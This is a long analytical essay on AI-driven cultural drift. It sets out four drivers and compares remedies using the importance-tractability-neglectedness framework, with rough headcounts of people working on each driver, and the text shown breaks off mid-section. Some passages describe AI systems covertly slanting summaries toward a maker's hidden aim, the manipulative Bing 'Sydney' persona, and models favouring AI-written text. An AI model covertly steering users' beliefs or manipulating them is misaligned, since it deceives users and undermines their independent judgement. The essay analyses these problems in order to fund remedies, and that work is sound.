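# Remedies for AI-driven cultural drift, compared by tractability and neglectedness

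## What AI-driven cultural drift is and its four drivers

AI-driven cultural drift is change in beliefs, practices, art and media that people did not choose and would not endorse, and that happens because AI systems help make and spread culture. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, draft stories, adverts and news copy. Other AI systems decide which songs, videos and posts a platform shows each user next, and they can sort manuscripts or summarise books for people who will never open them. Each of these uses may be harmless or welcome on its own, but the worry is that together they could change culture in ways that nobody chose or wanted.

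Not every change that AI causes counts as drift. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950 but rose sharply after the match, in part because players began to devise moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. Players adopted the new style because it won games, so this AI-driven change was a gain by their own standards. Researchers who study cultural evolution also use "drift" in an older, narrower sense, for change that happens without selection. In the sense used here, selection by machines and markets causes much of the change.

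### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the worry its best-known form in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, an argument they first circulated in January 2025. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without AI suddenly seizing power. People control these systems explicitly through votes and consumer choices. They also have a less obvious, implicit control, because the systems cannot run without human participation and so tend to stay somewhere near human preferences. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of control can weaken.

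The argument about culture is evolutionary, and Jan Kulveit restates it in a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Anything evolves if it varies, if some variants do better than others, and if variants pass on their features. Kulveit's example is Black Forest cake. Bakers make many versions. Some taste better, some use ingredients that are easy to get, and in the age of Instagram the ones that photograph well may spread further. The versions compete only in the sense that bakers copy some and forget others.

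Until recently every variant of this kind depended on people. A recipe or a creed lasted only if people remembered it, cared about it and lived to pass it on, which limited how much it could harm them. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year some 40,000 people had starved. Nobody holds the belief today, because it ruined the community that carried it. Similarly, a pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly.

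The limit is loose. Ideologies that lead one group to kill another have lasted very well, because the victims are outsiders and the believers survive to teach their children.

### What changes when AI systems make, select and consume culture

A virus that circulates mainly in animals and only occasionally infects humans doesn't depend on keeping those humans alive to spread. Kulveit thinks culture is approaching the same position. If AI systems write texts, other AI systems choose among them, and still others read the chosen texts and write new ones, an idea can persist whatever it does to people. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), a text on cultural evolution, likewise describes a feedback loop in which AI increasingly mediates the creation, transmission and selection of culture.

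Readers of Kulveit's essay pointed out in the comments that removing a limit on culture is different from pushing it in some direction. Ideas that no longer depend on human welfare might neither promote nor harm it. Kulveit expects a worse outcome, in which the most successful ideas are those that convince people to put more resources into having AI spread them. One reader replied that ideas might succeed among language models because of the models' quirks, and so be too strange to influence people much. There is not yet enough evidence to decide between these views.

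Tom Davidson, another writer on AI risk, objects that people will remain the main consumers of culture. They will own great wealth and have strong instincts against dying, he argues, so an ideology that harms them will fail in the market. Kulveit replies that money has never protected anyone from bad ideas, and that culture helps set the goals people spend it on. Davidson's argument seems sound for ideas whose harm shows quickly in the buyer's own life. It is weaker for tastes and beliefs whose effects are slow and spread over many people, and these make up most of cultural drift.

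AI systems consuming culture on their own account is the least realized part of AI-driven cultural drift. The nearest thing to a test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments there, from about 185,000 active agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average content of posts settled quickly while individual posts stayed varied. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, none had lasting influence, and no shared memory formed. *MoltNet* (2026), which tracks 148,000 agents over a month, found more adaptation. Agents posted more after they received many upvotes, took on the norms of particular forums and objected when others broke them. These norms are a beginning, but agents would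 also need shared memory to keep and build on a body of ideas, and Li and colleagues found none. Observers also still dispute how much of Moltbook is the work of people. For now, the drift that can be studied happens where people and AI systems mix.

Some scholars reject the idea that AI is a new kind of host. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a cultural technology, closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to intelligent agents. On this view, the models summarise and rearrange what people have made, and lose some of it in the process. Much of the worry about drift remains even if this view is right, because print and markets changed culture profoundly without having goals, and most of the causes of drift do not require AI to have goals either.

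### Four drivers, and the change that would stop each

The argument about hosts explains why a safeguard is weakening, but not what moves culture in one direction rather than another. Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know that. Four causes, here called drivers, are distinct enough to treat separately. A driver counts as distinct if some change would stop it and leave the others running.

For example, a first-time author is writing a novel about two sisters who inherit a failing seaside hotel. She, her literary agent, the online bookshop and many of her readers use AI.

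Convergent bias is the tendency of different AI models to produce similar outputs because they share training data and methods. For example, an author drafting a book asks a chatbot for a subplot, and it suggests a letter hidden behind the wallpaper. Other companies' chatbots give other authors similar suggestions. Each book may be better as a result, but books as a whole become duller. Models with truly different data and methods would end this convergence, but they wouldn't change how literary agents shortlist manuscripts or what bookshops promote.

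It is unclear how strong this tendency is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models' open-ended writing is markedly similar and that this will harm human creativity in the long term. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Four separate methods of analysis contradicted the finding that models asked for a metaphor involving time give answers that fall into just two clusters. The original work had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any set of answers look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity after correcting for this, and they do not claim to settle whether the hivemind is real.

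Machine preference is the tendency of AI systems to favour AI-made items more than human judges do. It operates through selectors, which are AI systems that rank, recommend, buy, cite or shortlist items for people. For example, a literary agent might receive hundreds of pitches and let a language model pick twenty. If the model rates a chatbot-polished pitch above an equally good one in a writer's own words, as experiments on such choices suggest it may, the polished pitch can get through while a plainer pitch for a better book does not. Writers then learn to polish their pitches with chatbots. Using a human reader, or a selector whose choices matched those of human judges, would stop this, but the drafts the agent receives would still resemble one another.

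Commercial pressure is the influence of low production costs and attention-based revenue on what gets made and shown. A publisher can now bring out many AI-assisted hotel novels for the price of a few carefully edited ones. The bookshop's recommender, the selector that decides what each customer sees next, ranks them by clicks and sales. Brinkmann and colleagues note that business models commonly gear such algorithms towards engagement, that emotionally and morally charged material draws it, and that creators adjust their work to what they expect to spread furthest. So the editor asks for a drowning in chapter one, and would keep doing so even with varied models and fair selectors, unless the financial incentives changed.

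The pressure may not show in the content at first. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models competition between information producers and an AI that synthesises their information. While the AI is only moderately reliable, prices and producers' margins fall, but their content stays the same. Once the AI is reliable enough to draw away some of their consumers, each producer faces a different audience and edits for it. The model covers information, not fiction, so it applies to novels only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to take unchanged content as a sign that AI is having no effect.

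Goal-directed influence occurs when an AI system steers beliefs or tastes towards its own aim or one its makers have hidden in it. Many people will know the hotel novel only from a chatbot's summary. Suppose the chatbot's maker has trained it to speak well of large hotel chains, and the summary presents the sisters' refusal to sell as stubbornness. No single reader could detect the slant, and it would recur in every conversation about the book. Recommenders have mostly shaped preferences through the position of items in a list, but a language model can argue with its user, which Brinkmann and colleagues identify as new. Removing the aim from the model would stop this driver. The other three would continue because they, like the parasitic ideas in Kulveit's essay, don't require anyone to intend the result.

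The test separates the causes, but their effects still interact. Cheap production determines how many novels pass through AI, so weaker commercial pressure would shrink the other effects too. A selector that favours text like its own will find more of it if all models write alike. Some cases seem at first to fit two headings. A company that trains its chatbot to praise the books it sells does so for money, but this counts as goal-directed influence because the trained habit would stay in the model until someone removed it, even if the money stopped.

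### Two amplifiers

AI output is reused as training data, and culture changes faster than it used to. Both processes make drift worse without adding a direction of their own, and all four drivers would continue if either process stopped.

A comic early case of AI output returning to AI systems began in May 2024, when Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, repeating an eleven-year-old joke from Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the darker example of "Sydney", the volatile and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Reports of Sydney spread through the press and social media, and people could later prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour.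 The paper treats this as a cultural strain that the training loop propagates. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that models can imitate a character they have read a lot about.

When models train repeatedly on machine-made text, their outputs can narrow to a few traits, which researchers call model collapse. Brinkmann and colleagues trace it to a bias that favours whatever is already common and grows with each round. This loop counts as an amplifier because it strengthens a tendency the model already has. Once the hotel novel and the many others like it enter the next training set, next year's chatbot will be slightly more likely to write about a letter behind the wallpaper.

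Speed is another driver. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and a language model can likewise produce and try out variants of a story or slogan far faster than people can pass them on. Societies correct bad ideas partly by watching what happens to those who adopt them. The harm from the Xhosa prophecy was plain within a year. Societies may never correct an idea this way if its harm takes a decade to appear and the idea has changed form many times by then.

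### Dividing by displacement or by cause

Sahoo divides the subject differently, into three mechanisms of memetic capture. In this process, AI agents progressively displace the ways communities produce, select, transmit and contest culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise what has happened. AI displaces production when AI-made works are cheaper and better tailored to each person than human ones. It displaces selection when algorithms take over the choice of what reaches people, and participation when people form and argue over their values with AI companions, tutors and therapists instead of with each other.

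This shows where people have been displaced, which makes it a good basis for measurement, and Sahoo uses it to build an index of human influence. It is less useful for choosing remedies, because the same displacement can have different causes. For example, the literary agency might have handed its whole shortlist to a model. If the model overrates AI prose, engineers can retrain it. If the agency automated because it could not pay readers, retraining would not solve the money problem, and a subsidy might do more. If the vendor had planted a bias toward one publisher's list, the model would need an audit.

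Displacement and drift can also occur without each other. A model that shortlisted exactly the books that literary agents would have chosen would displace the agents without changing culture. A novelist who has read chatbot prose for a year may have drifted considerably, even though she still writes every word herself.

Sahoo's scheme does cover a loss that the four drivers leave out. A companion chatbot with varied opinions, no hidden aim and no commercial interest in keeping its user talking would still take up hours in which that user might have argued with a neighbour.

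### Judging drift from inside a culture

The definition of drift depends on what people would endorse, and culture shapes what people endorse. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem. Kulveit gives the example of the large crosses on Alpine summits, which people want there because their culture taught them to, not because of any biological need. People notice when they lose a job, but people whose tastes have shifted experience only the new tastes and may see no loss. Kulveit says that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections cannot be enough, since they rely on the judgement that drift alters, and wants rules in place before AI systems enter cultural life.

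Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, count the feedback that reinforces a risk but leave out the feedback that would check it, as when people reinterpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline is inevitable. It has less force against the claim that drift can make itself hard to notice, because Jedlička draws on the history of weapons, where people could see what they were resisting, and a slow change of taste is much less visible.

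Partial yardsticks are possible despite the reflexivity problem, which, taken to its limit, would rule out any verdict, since churches, states and advertisers shaped people's tastes long before chatbots did. Most people object to a hidden aim once they learn of it, whatever their tastes. For machine preference, researchers can compare a selector's choices with those of human judges of the same texts. But judges who read chatbot prose every day may come to like it, which would close the measured gap even though culture had kept changing. Human judgements recorded now, before that happens, would give later researchers a baseline.

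## How to estimate where one more person or grant helps most

Recording human judgements as a baseline, retraining a selector and auditing a chatbot for hidden aims all take money and working time, so a funder with one grant has to choose. The funder needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the good that the next unit of effort does given what others are already doing. Ranking the four drivers by harm is not enough, because a thousand capable people may already be working on the worst one, or nobody may know how to weaken it.

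Few people can guess marginal value directly, so people who compare charitable causes usually break it into three factors. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now.

### How the three factors got their definitions

Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. He developed it while choosing causes for GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

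In December 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached almost the same factors by a different route, modelling research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. He compared spending an extra dollar today with spending it a year later. The benefit of spending it today came out as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending so far, and k reflects how likely further work is to succeed. These correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt took the match as some evidence for the older model, because he had not been trying to reproduce it.

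80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, turned the factors into a scoring system. At first it scored "solvability", its word for tractability, by qualitative judgement. 80,000 Hours (2017) then redefined it as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, which might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* fit together like this:

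(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The share solved and the percentage increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave the good done by each extra person. The same calculation works for each extra dollar.

A writer who posts as Arepo objects in *Against neglectedness* (2017) that this cancelling is empty, because one could multiply and divide by any quantity, such as the number of dragons in Westeros, and get the same answer. A reader replied in the comments that the choice of factors is practical, because people can count the workers in a field and form some view of what twice as many would achieve, but few can say directly how much good one more worker would do.

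### The value of the next person

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that the equation is true however effort turns into results. It therefore can't predict anything by itself. A prediction needs an assumption about returns, usually that each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Going from 10 people to 20 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

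Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, s the share that each doubling solves, and x the effort the problem receives now. Since some early level x₀, effort has doubled log₂(x/x₀) times, so the good done over that time is

G(x) = I · s · log₂(x/x₀) = I · s · ln(x/x₀) / ln 2

The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so

marginal value = I · s / (x · ln 2)

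where ln 2 is about 0.69. If a field is ten times larger, the next unit is worth a tenth as much. The formula gives the value of a small step. When n people arrive together, the exact gain is I · s · log₂(1 + n/x).

Suppose three problems are equally large and equally tractable, so that doubling the number of people working on any one of them solves 5% of it. They differ only in how many people work on them now.

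| People now in the field | Doublings added by 1 more person | Doublings added by 10 more people | Share of the problem those 10 solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.07% |

The ten recruits do about seventy times as much good in the smallest field as in the largest if the two fields have the same I × s. The largest field would be the better choice only if its I × s were more than seventy times as great. Within the smallest field, the tenth recruit adds little more than half as much as the first.

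A 50% increase in effort can do more than half as much good as a doubling, so the estimate should include the logarithm. A comment beneath *Against neglectedness* gives an example in which each person in a poor village already receives $2,000, which brings 9 units of wellbeing. A total of $3,000 would bring 12 units, $4,000 would bring 14, and $5,000 would bring 15, at which point poverty is over. Doubling the $2,000 adds 5 units, or a third of the 15, so halving that gain values an extra $1,000 at 2.5 units. The logarithmic formula gives 2.9, which is closer to the true gain of 3.

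The spending that x should include depends on who else is funding the work. For a lone funder, Cotton-Barratt uses all spending to date. If others will keep funding the work anyway, he uses the field's current annual spending, because an extra dollar then mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. If annual spending is $5 billion, one more dollar makes it arrive one five-billionth of a year sooner.

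He applies this to nuclear fusion, assuming that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that research costs $5 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The value of an extra dollar is then 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so this amounts to a 7.5% chance of success per doubling. Assuming a thousandfold increase instead would lower the value only to about $14.

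Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors, because the estimate depends only on the logarithm of the amount of work still needed. The exceptions are problems that may be impossible to solve, such as building a perpetual motion machine, or whose solutions are certainly far off, such as travel to other stars.

### Whether each doubling really solves the same share

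Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect equal returns per doubling of effort. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others but no more valuable on average, and people solve the easy ones first. If about as many problems take ten to a hundred days as take a hundred to a thousand, each tenfold increase in effort solves a similar number.

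Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources spent on them grew exponentially. He also cites American drug approvals, which show the same pattern, although he grants that other causes may contribute to it.

The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Much of the research on AI-driven cultural drift is only a few years old, so the square-root result is relevant. If returns in two fields follow that curve, ten recruits do about eight times as much good in a field of 10 people as in a field of 1,000. Under the logarithmic rule, they would do about seventy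 times as much. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, so the square root is best treated as a second scenario.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points (a factor of 100), and treats a difference of three points (a factor of about 30) or fewer as a close call. By that standard, when all else is equal, a hundredfold difference in headcount is just enough to rank one problem above another, but a tenfold difference is too small.

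### When a crowded field is the better choice

Arepo doubts that headcount deserves even this much weight, arguing that whether returns diminish is an empirical question and the answer differs by field. Early workers may have to find out which approaches work before anyone can use them, which makes later work more valuable. A huge problem has more easy tasks, so they take longer to run out. A field may also be full of people working on the wrong things. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Arepo counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, the issue most of the essay's readers would have thought most urgent.

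If people choose sensibly, a field with many workers is also probably worth working in. Commenters replied that people think much less carefully about which cause to enter than about what to do within it, and that even newcomers who chose at random would use up some of the best opportunities by chance. They added that someone in a crowded field is more likely to do work that another person would have done anyway.

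80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. One bad reason for neglecting cultural drift is that it is hard to notice from the inside, so few people will demand a remedy, however much good it would do. Some approaches are neglected for better reasons, for instance because competent people have tried them and given up.

The animal charities suggest counting effort at the level where someone would act, because a crowded field can include work that almost nobody does. For example, thousands of engineers may work on recommenders while hardly anyone tests which settings would narrow or widen what people read. Anyone considering that testing work should count only the people who do it. Arepo's argument therefore shows that a cause shouldn't be quickly dismissed as "not very neglected", but it doesn't undermine the formula when effort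 is counted carefully.

Arepo's argument is strongest for individuals. A few people doing unusual things often achieve most of the progress, so personal fit may outweigh any difference in headcount. 80,000 Hours allows a factor of up to 100 for personal fit, which is as large as the ratio between a field of 1,000 people and a field of 10. Fit matters more to a researcher choosing what to do next than to a funder, who can look for the right person.

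### Drawing the same boundary around harm and effort

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in such back-of-the-envelope calculations, warns against measuring the importance of a whole mission but counting only the people who work on it under one name. With convergent bias, for example, someone might take the scale to be all the growing sameness in books, songs and films, then count only a dozen researchers who publish on "homogenisation" and leave out engineers who vary their models' outputs to please customers.

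80,000 Hours counts only the people who intend to solve the problem, because accidental help is hard to measure. It makes up for this by lowering its estimate of solvability. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general medical research, so doubling the small number of people who work on ageing directly would speed up progress less than you would expect from their number alone. The count can also include people working against each other. Arepo notes that campaigners for and against nuclear power both count as working on climate change, even if their efforts cancel out. The same problem arises with commercial pressure on culture, because one company may employ both staff who tune a recommender to hold attention and staff who try to limit the damage.

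A single remedy may also be able to fix only part of the drift, however much money it gets. A fairer selector can reduce only the drift that passes through selectors, so that part is the scale to use when estimating its benefit.

Estimates can be badly wrong when a problem's boundaries are vague. *ITN 201* describes a project to vaccinate 100 people whose backers redefine it to include 100,000 more in a war zone, whom nobody can reach. Its importance rises about a thousandfold, while its neglectedness barely changes. A common rule of thumb holds that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100, so a careless analyst divides tractability by 100 and concludes that the project is ten times better than before. But the extra money would still go to the original 100 people. Defining the problem as "protecting human culture from AI" can lead to the same error, since it covers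 many harms that nobody can yet do anything about.

### Fields too small to get anything done

The formula doesn't work for an empty field, because it divides by x. In a very small field, one more person may achieve nothing, however neglected the subject is. For example, if a study needs six people and the field has two, adding a third isn't enough to run it. Arepo calls the extreme case a clustered value problem, one that yields almost nothing until the work is finished, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, so diminishing returns don't apply.

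Cotton-Barratt's model already covers some problems whose value comes all at once, such as fusion. Nobody knows how much work fusion needs, so each doubling of effort adds a similar chance of solving it. 80,000 Hours likewise scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. When value comes all at once, the formula fails only if people know roughly how much work is needed and that current effort falls far short of it.

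Set-up costs are harder to dismiss. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) observes that the three factors are an application of the chain rule, so they hold for returns of any shape, including a curve that stays flat until a threshold and then rises. But you can't work out the value of the next person from a headcount unless you know the curve. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder instead replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of additional work and also covers constant or increasing returns.

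Two precautions prevent most of the problems with these estimates. The first is to assume, as 80,000 Hours does, that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem until a thorough search shows otherwise. This prevents infinite scores and allows for people whose work is not widely known. The second is to estimate the effect of adding enough people and money to finish something, such as one study. 80,000 Hours suspects that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. If so, a field of two people may need a grant for four more, while a single extra person would be wasted.

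### Estimating a single remedy directly

People usually fund a particular study, campaign or piece of software rather than a whole problem. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, argues that the three factors assess problems, whereas donors choose between solutions. He recommends estimating what a solution has achieved, weighing the strength of the evidence, and then asking whether new money would achieve as much. He used a looser version of this method when he chose to donate to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group. A donor who knows how much a given grant would change a known quantity doesn't need to estimate the size of the whole problem or count who else works on it.

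In a reply beneath Dickens's essay, 80,000 Hours accepts this for established solutions with a track record. For new areas it prefers to start from the problem. It notes that donors usually fund organisations, which may change their methods and then need good opportunities nearby. Funders who stay with one problem also learn from each grant how to make the next. The organisation's current guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, also applies the three factors to projects within an area, for example to compare malaria research with HIV research.

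Among remedies for cultural drift, government broadcasting quotas have decades of results to examine, while some ways of retraining a model have been tried only in experiments. The three factors are suited to comparing drivers of drift, and direct evidence, where it exists, to comparing remedies for the same driver.

### Five questions for every remedy

The hardest number to estimate is s, the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Five questions help with the estimate.

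1. Is there a number the remedy should move? For machine preference it could be the gap between a selector's choices and those of human judges. The number also has to be a sound one. A remedy judged by the similarity measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised could seem to fail or succeed for no real reason.

2. Has the number moved, in an experiment or in the field? 80,000 Hours starts from the assumption that an intervention does little and raises its estimate as evidence comes in. A result from one model in a laboratory should raise it less than a change that lasted for months on a working platform.

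3. Who can make the change? An author can switch chatbots tomorrow, but only the company that runs a recommender can alter its ranking, and only a legislature can force the company to. If the people in control have no reason to act, more research on the remedy adds little, and the next grant may do more good by paying for someone to persuade them.

4. Is there a precedent? A comparable measure from before AI, such as a quota or a labelling rule, can show whether the effect survives lobbying and evasion. It can also show that the approach has already failed. The result to look for is a change in what people read, watched or heard, since a government can enforce a rule fully and leave tastes exactly where they were.

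5. How could it backfire? Nothing in the formula stops s from being negative. A selector trained to mark down chatbot prose might also reject a human author who happens to write that way. A weak label or audit could persuade regulators that they had dealt with the problem.

A "no" to the second question is often a reason to spend a little money. 80,000 Hours looks for promising but unproven interventions that can be tested cheaply, and it counts what people learn from working on a new problem as part of the benefit. If a remedy has a clear measure of success and a willing platform but no trial yet, the best next grant would fund the trial. If the trial shows no improvement, other funders can avoid the same mistake.

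## Counting who already works on each driver

To judge how neglected a driver is, a funder needs to know how much effort it receives each year. No census of work on cultural drift seems to exist, and searching for people who use the phrase would miss almost everyone doing relevant work. An engineer who stops a search engine from overrating chatbot prose may see the job as fixing a ranking error, and a civil servant who questions a video platform about its recommender may see it as consumer protection. Counting such people means finding their papers, employers and budgets, then converting everything into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year.

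### What to count, and how to convert it

What to count depends on the field. People are easiest to count where organisations specialise, as many do in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as intended. Papers are a better measure where the work is spread across university groups that mostly do other things. Enforcement staff are worth counting wherever a law already covers the problem, because a law changes little if nobody checks compliance. Funding is mainly useful for checking the other counts.

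Papers turn into FTEs in two steps:

person-years per paper = lead author's time + (number of authors − 1) × each co-author's time

FTE = papers per year × person-years per paper × allowance for papers missed

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) tests whether language models favour their own writing and cites 21 papers on related questions. Those papers have at least 103 author credits, or about five each. A reasonable guess is that a lead author spends 0.3 to 0.7 of a year on a paper and each co-author 0.02 to 0.1. At those rates, a five-author paper takes 0.4 to 1.1 person-years, and all 21 took roughly 8 to 23, much less than a count of author credits would suggest.

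Dividing annual spending by the cost of a person-year, perhaps $150,000 to $500,000 including overheads, gives the number of people it funds. At that cost, the minimum of $1 million a year that 80,000 Hours assumes for any problem pays for two to seven people.

Dividing spending by headcount can also expose a doubtful figure. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts research on AI alignment and control at around 1,000 people and about $1 billion. That is about $1 million per person, far more than most researchers cost. Some of the money may pay for computing, but 80,000 Hours also calls the $1 billion an upper estimate and says the true amount could be much lower.

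Only part of the work in most fields bears on a given driver, so a field's total needs a discount. We can estimate the discount by sampling the field's papers, judging whether each one's success would weaken the driver, and multiplying the total by the share that would. Even a list with a relevant heading can include papers that don't count. *LLM IR Bias Fairness Survey*, by Dai, Xu and colleagues, is a public reading list on bias and fairness in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. It has nineteen entries under "Bias in Data Collection", including the technical report on Llama 2, a general-purpose language model. Only eight concern a preference for AI-made items, and two of those are versions of the same paper, so the count is seven.

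Both the full figure and the discounted one are worth keeping, with a separate note of any work that strengthens the driver.

### Convergent bias

Two research communities work on problems close to convergent bias. Fairness researchers, many of whom publish at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, study whether AI systems treat groups of people equally. Cultural-alignment researchers, who publish mostly at language-processing conferences such as ACL and EMNLP, study whose values and customs a model's answers reflect. Both could succeed without making models differ from one another. Every chatbot could treat men and women equally and know the wedding customs of forty countries, yet still suggest the same story idea.

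A rough guess is that these conferences publish 500 to 1,000 papers a year on fairness, bias and culture. If each paper takes 0.4 to 1.1 person-years, that comes to 200 to 1,100 FTEs.

The reading list that Dai and colleagues keep gives some idea of the discount. Of the 51 different papers it lists under "Unfairness", most concern matters such as gender bias, toxic language or discrimination between users. Only one, *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, has a title that mentions more varied output as a goal. That is 2%, but with a sample that small, the true share could be up to about 10%. The list also covers search and recommendation better than cultural alignment, so 2% is probably too low for the conferences as a whole. Shares of 2% and 10% give 4 and 110 FTEs.

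AI companies also employ people to make outputs more varied because customers dislike repetition. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI. If one in a hundred of them worked on variety, that would add at most 100 FTEs. This puts the direct effort on convergent bias between 5 and 200 FTEs, though nearly every step in this estimate is a guess.

### Commercial pressure

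Several thousand people probably work on recommenders, most of them at companies, and the number could be as high as 20,000. Most of the company engineers are paid to hold users' attention, so their work should be counted as contributing to the drift rather than remedying it.

Some academic research pushes against commercial pressure. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, draws on studies of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend whatever is already popular, and of ways to make a system try less familiar items. It cites a field study of a correction for popularity bias by Klimashevskaia and colleagues (2023). Such trials need a platform's cooperation, which most academics do not have.

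The review also cites a paper on source bias in recommenders, a form of machine preference. A careful count includes such a paper once, under the driver that its remedy would weaken. At a guess, 50 to 300 FTE researchers, inside and outside companies, study how to rank for something other than attention.

The count also includes enforcement staff at regulators. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Together they probably have between 400 and 1,000 people working on these two laws. Much of the work concerns illegal content, child protection and platforms' required filings. If 5% to 10% of the staff examine how recommenders rank ordinary content, that is 20 to 100 full-time equivalents. Including the national authorities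 that share DSA enforcement would raise both estimates.

These totals leave out arts councils, public broadcasters and film funds, which exist partly to pay for culture that the market would not. Including them would bring the number of people working against commercial pressure to tens of thousands. A funder considering subsidies for novelists should use that larger number, but someone considering a change to a recommender should not, because a drama commissioner at a public broadcaster has no say in how a video platform ranks its clips.

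### Goal-directed influence

80,000 Hours took its figure of 1,000 people, the best-known headcount in AI safety, from a September 2025 tally. That tally found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours describes the total as people researching alignment and control, but the tally counted only about 600 FTEs in technical research of any kind.

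The tally estimates staff organisation by organisation, which causes errors in both directions. It misses researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, including many in universities and in China. After it appeared, a member of one centre listed at 10 people put the number at about 18, while someone at a university institute listed at 25 thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on advanced AI. The technical side had also been growing by about 21% a year, so its 620 active FTEs would be about 750 by now. A fair range for the whole field in late 2026 is 700 to 2,000 FTEs.

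Much of that effort would not address goal-directed influence as defined here, because alignment aims to make a model do what its makers intend. The makers of the chatbot trained to speak well of large hotel chains intend its slant, so better alignment would only make the slant more reliable. The relevant people are those who could find an aim in a model regardless of who put it there. They are mostly interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings, and evaluators, who test its behaviour.

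The organisations the tally lists under those two headings have about 220 FTEs. Many of their staff work on other questions, such as how long a task a model can complete. If a quarter to half of their work helps detect hidden aims, that amounts to 55 to 110 FTEs. 80,000 Hours also counts "tens" of people who focus on AI-enabled concentration of power, a risk that includes models with secret political loyalties. Adding 10 to 90 FTEs for them gives a direct effort of 65 to 200 FTEs.

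### Machine preference

Researchers already study machine preference under several names, but no well-known organisation has made it a mission, which can make the problem look more neglected than it is. *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) uses the term "source bias" for search models' tendency to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers who study AI judges, the language models that grade other models' answers, call a related tendency "self-preference".

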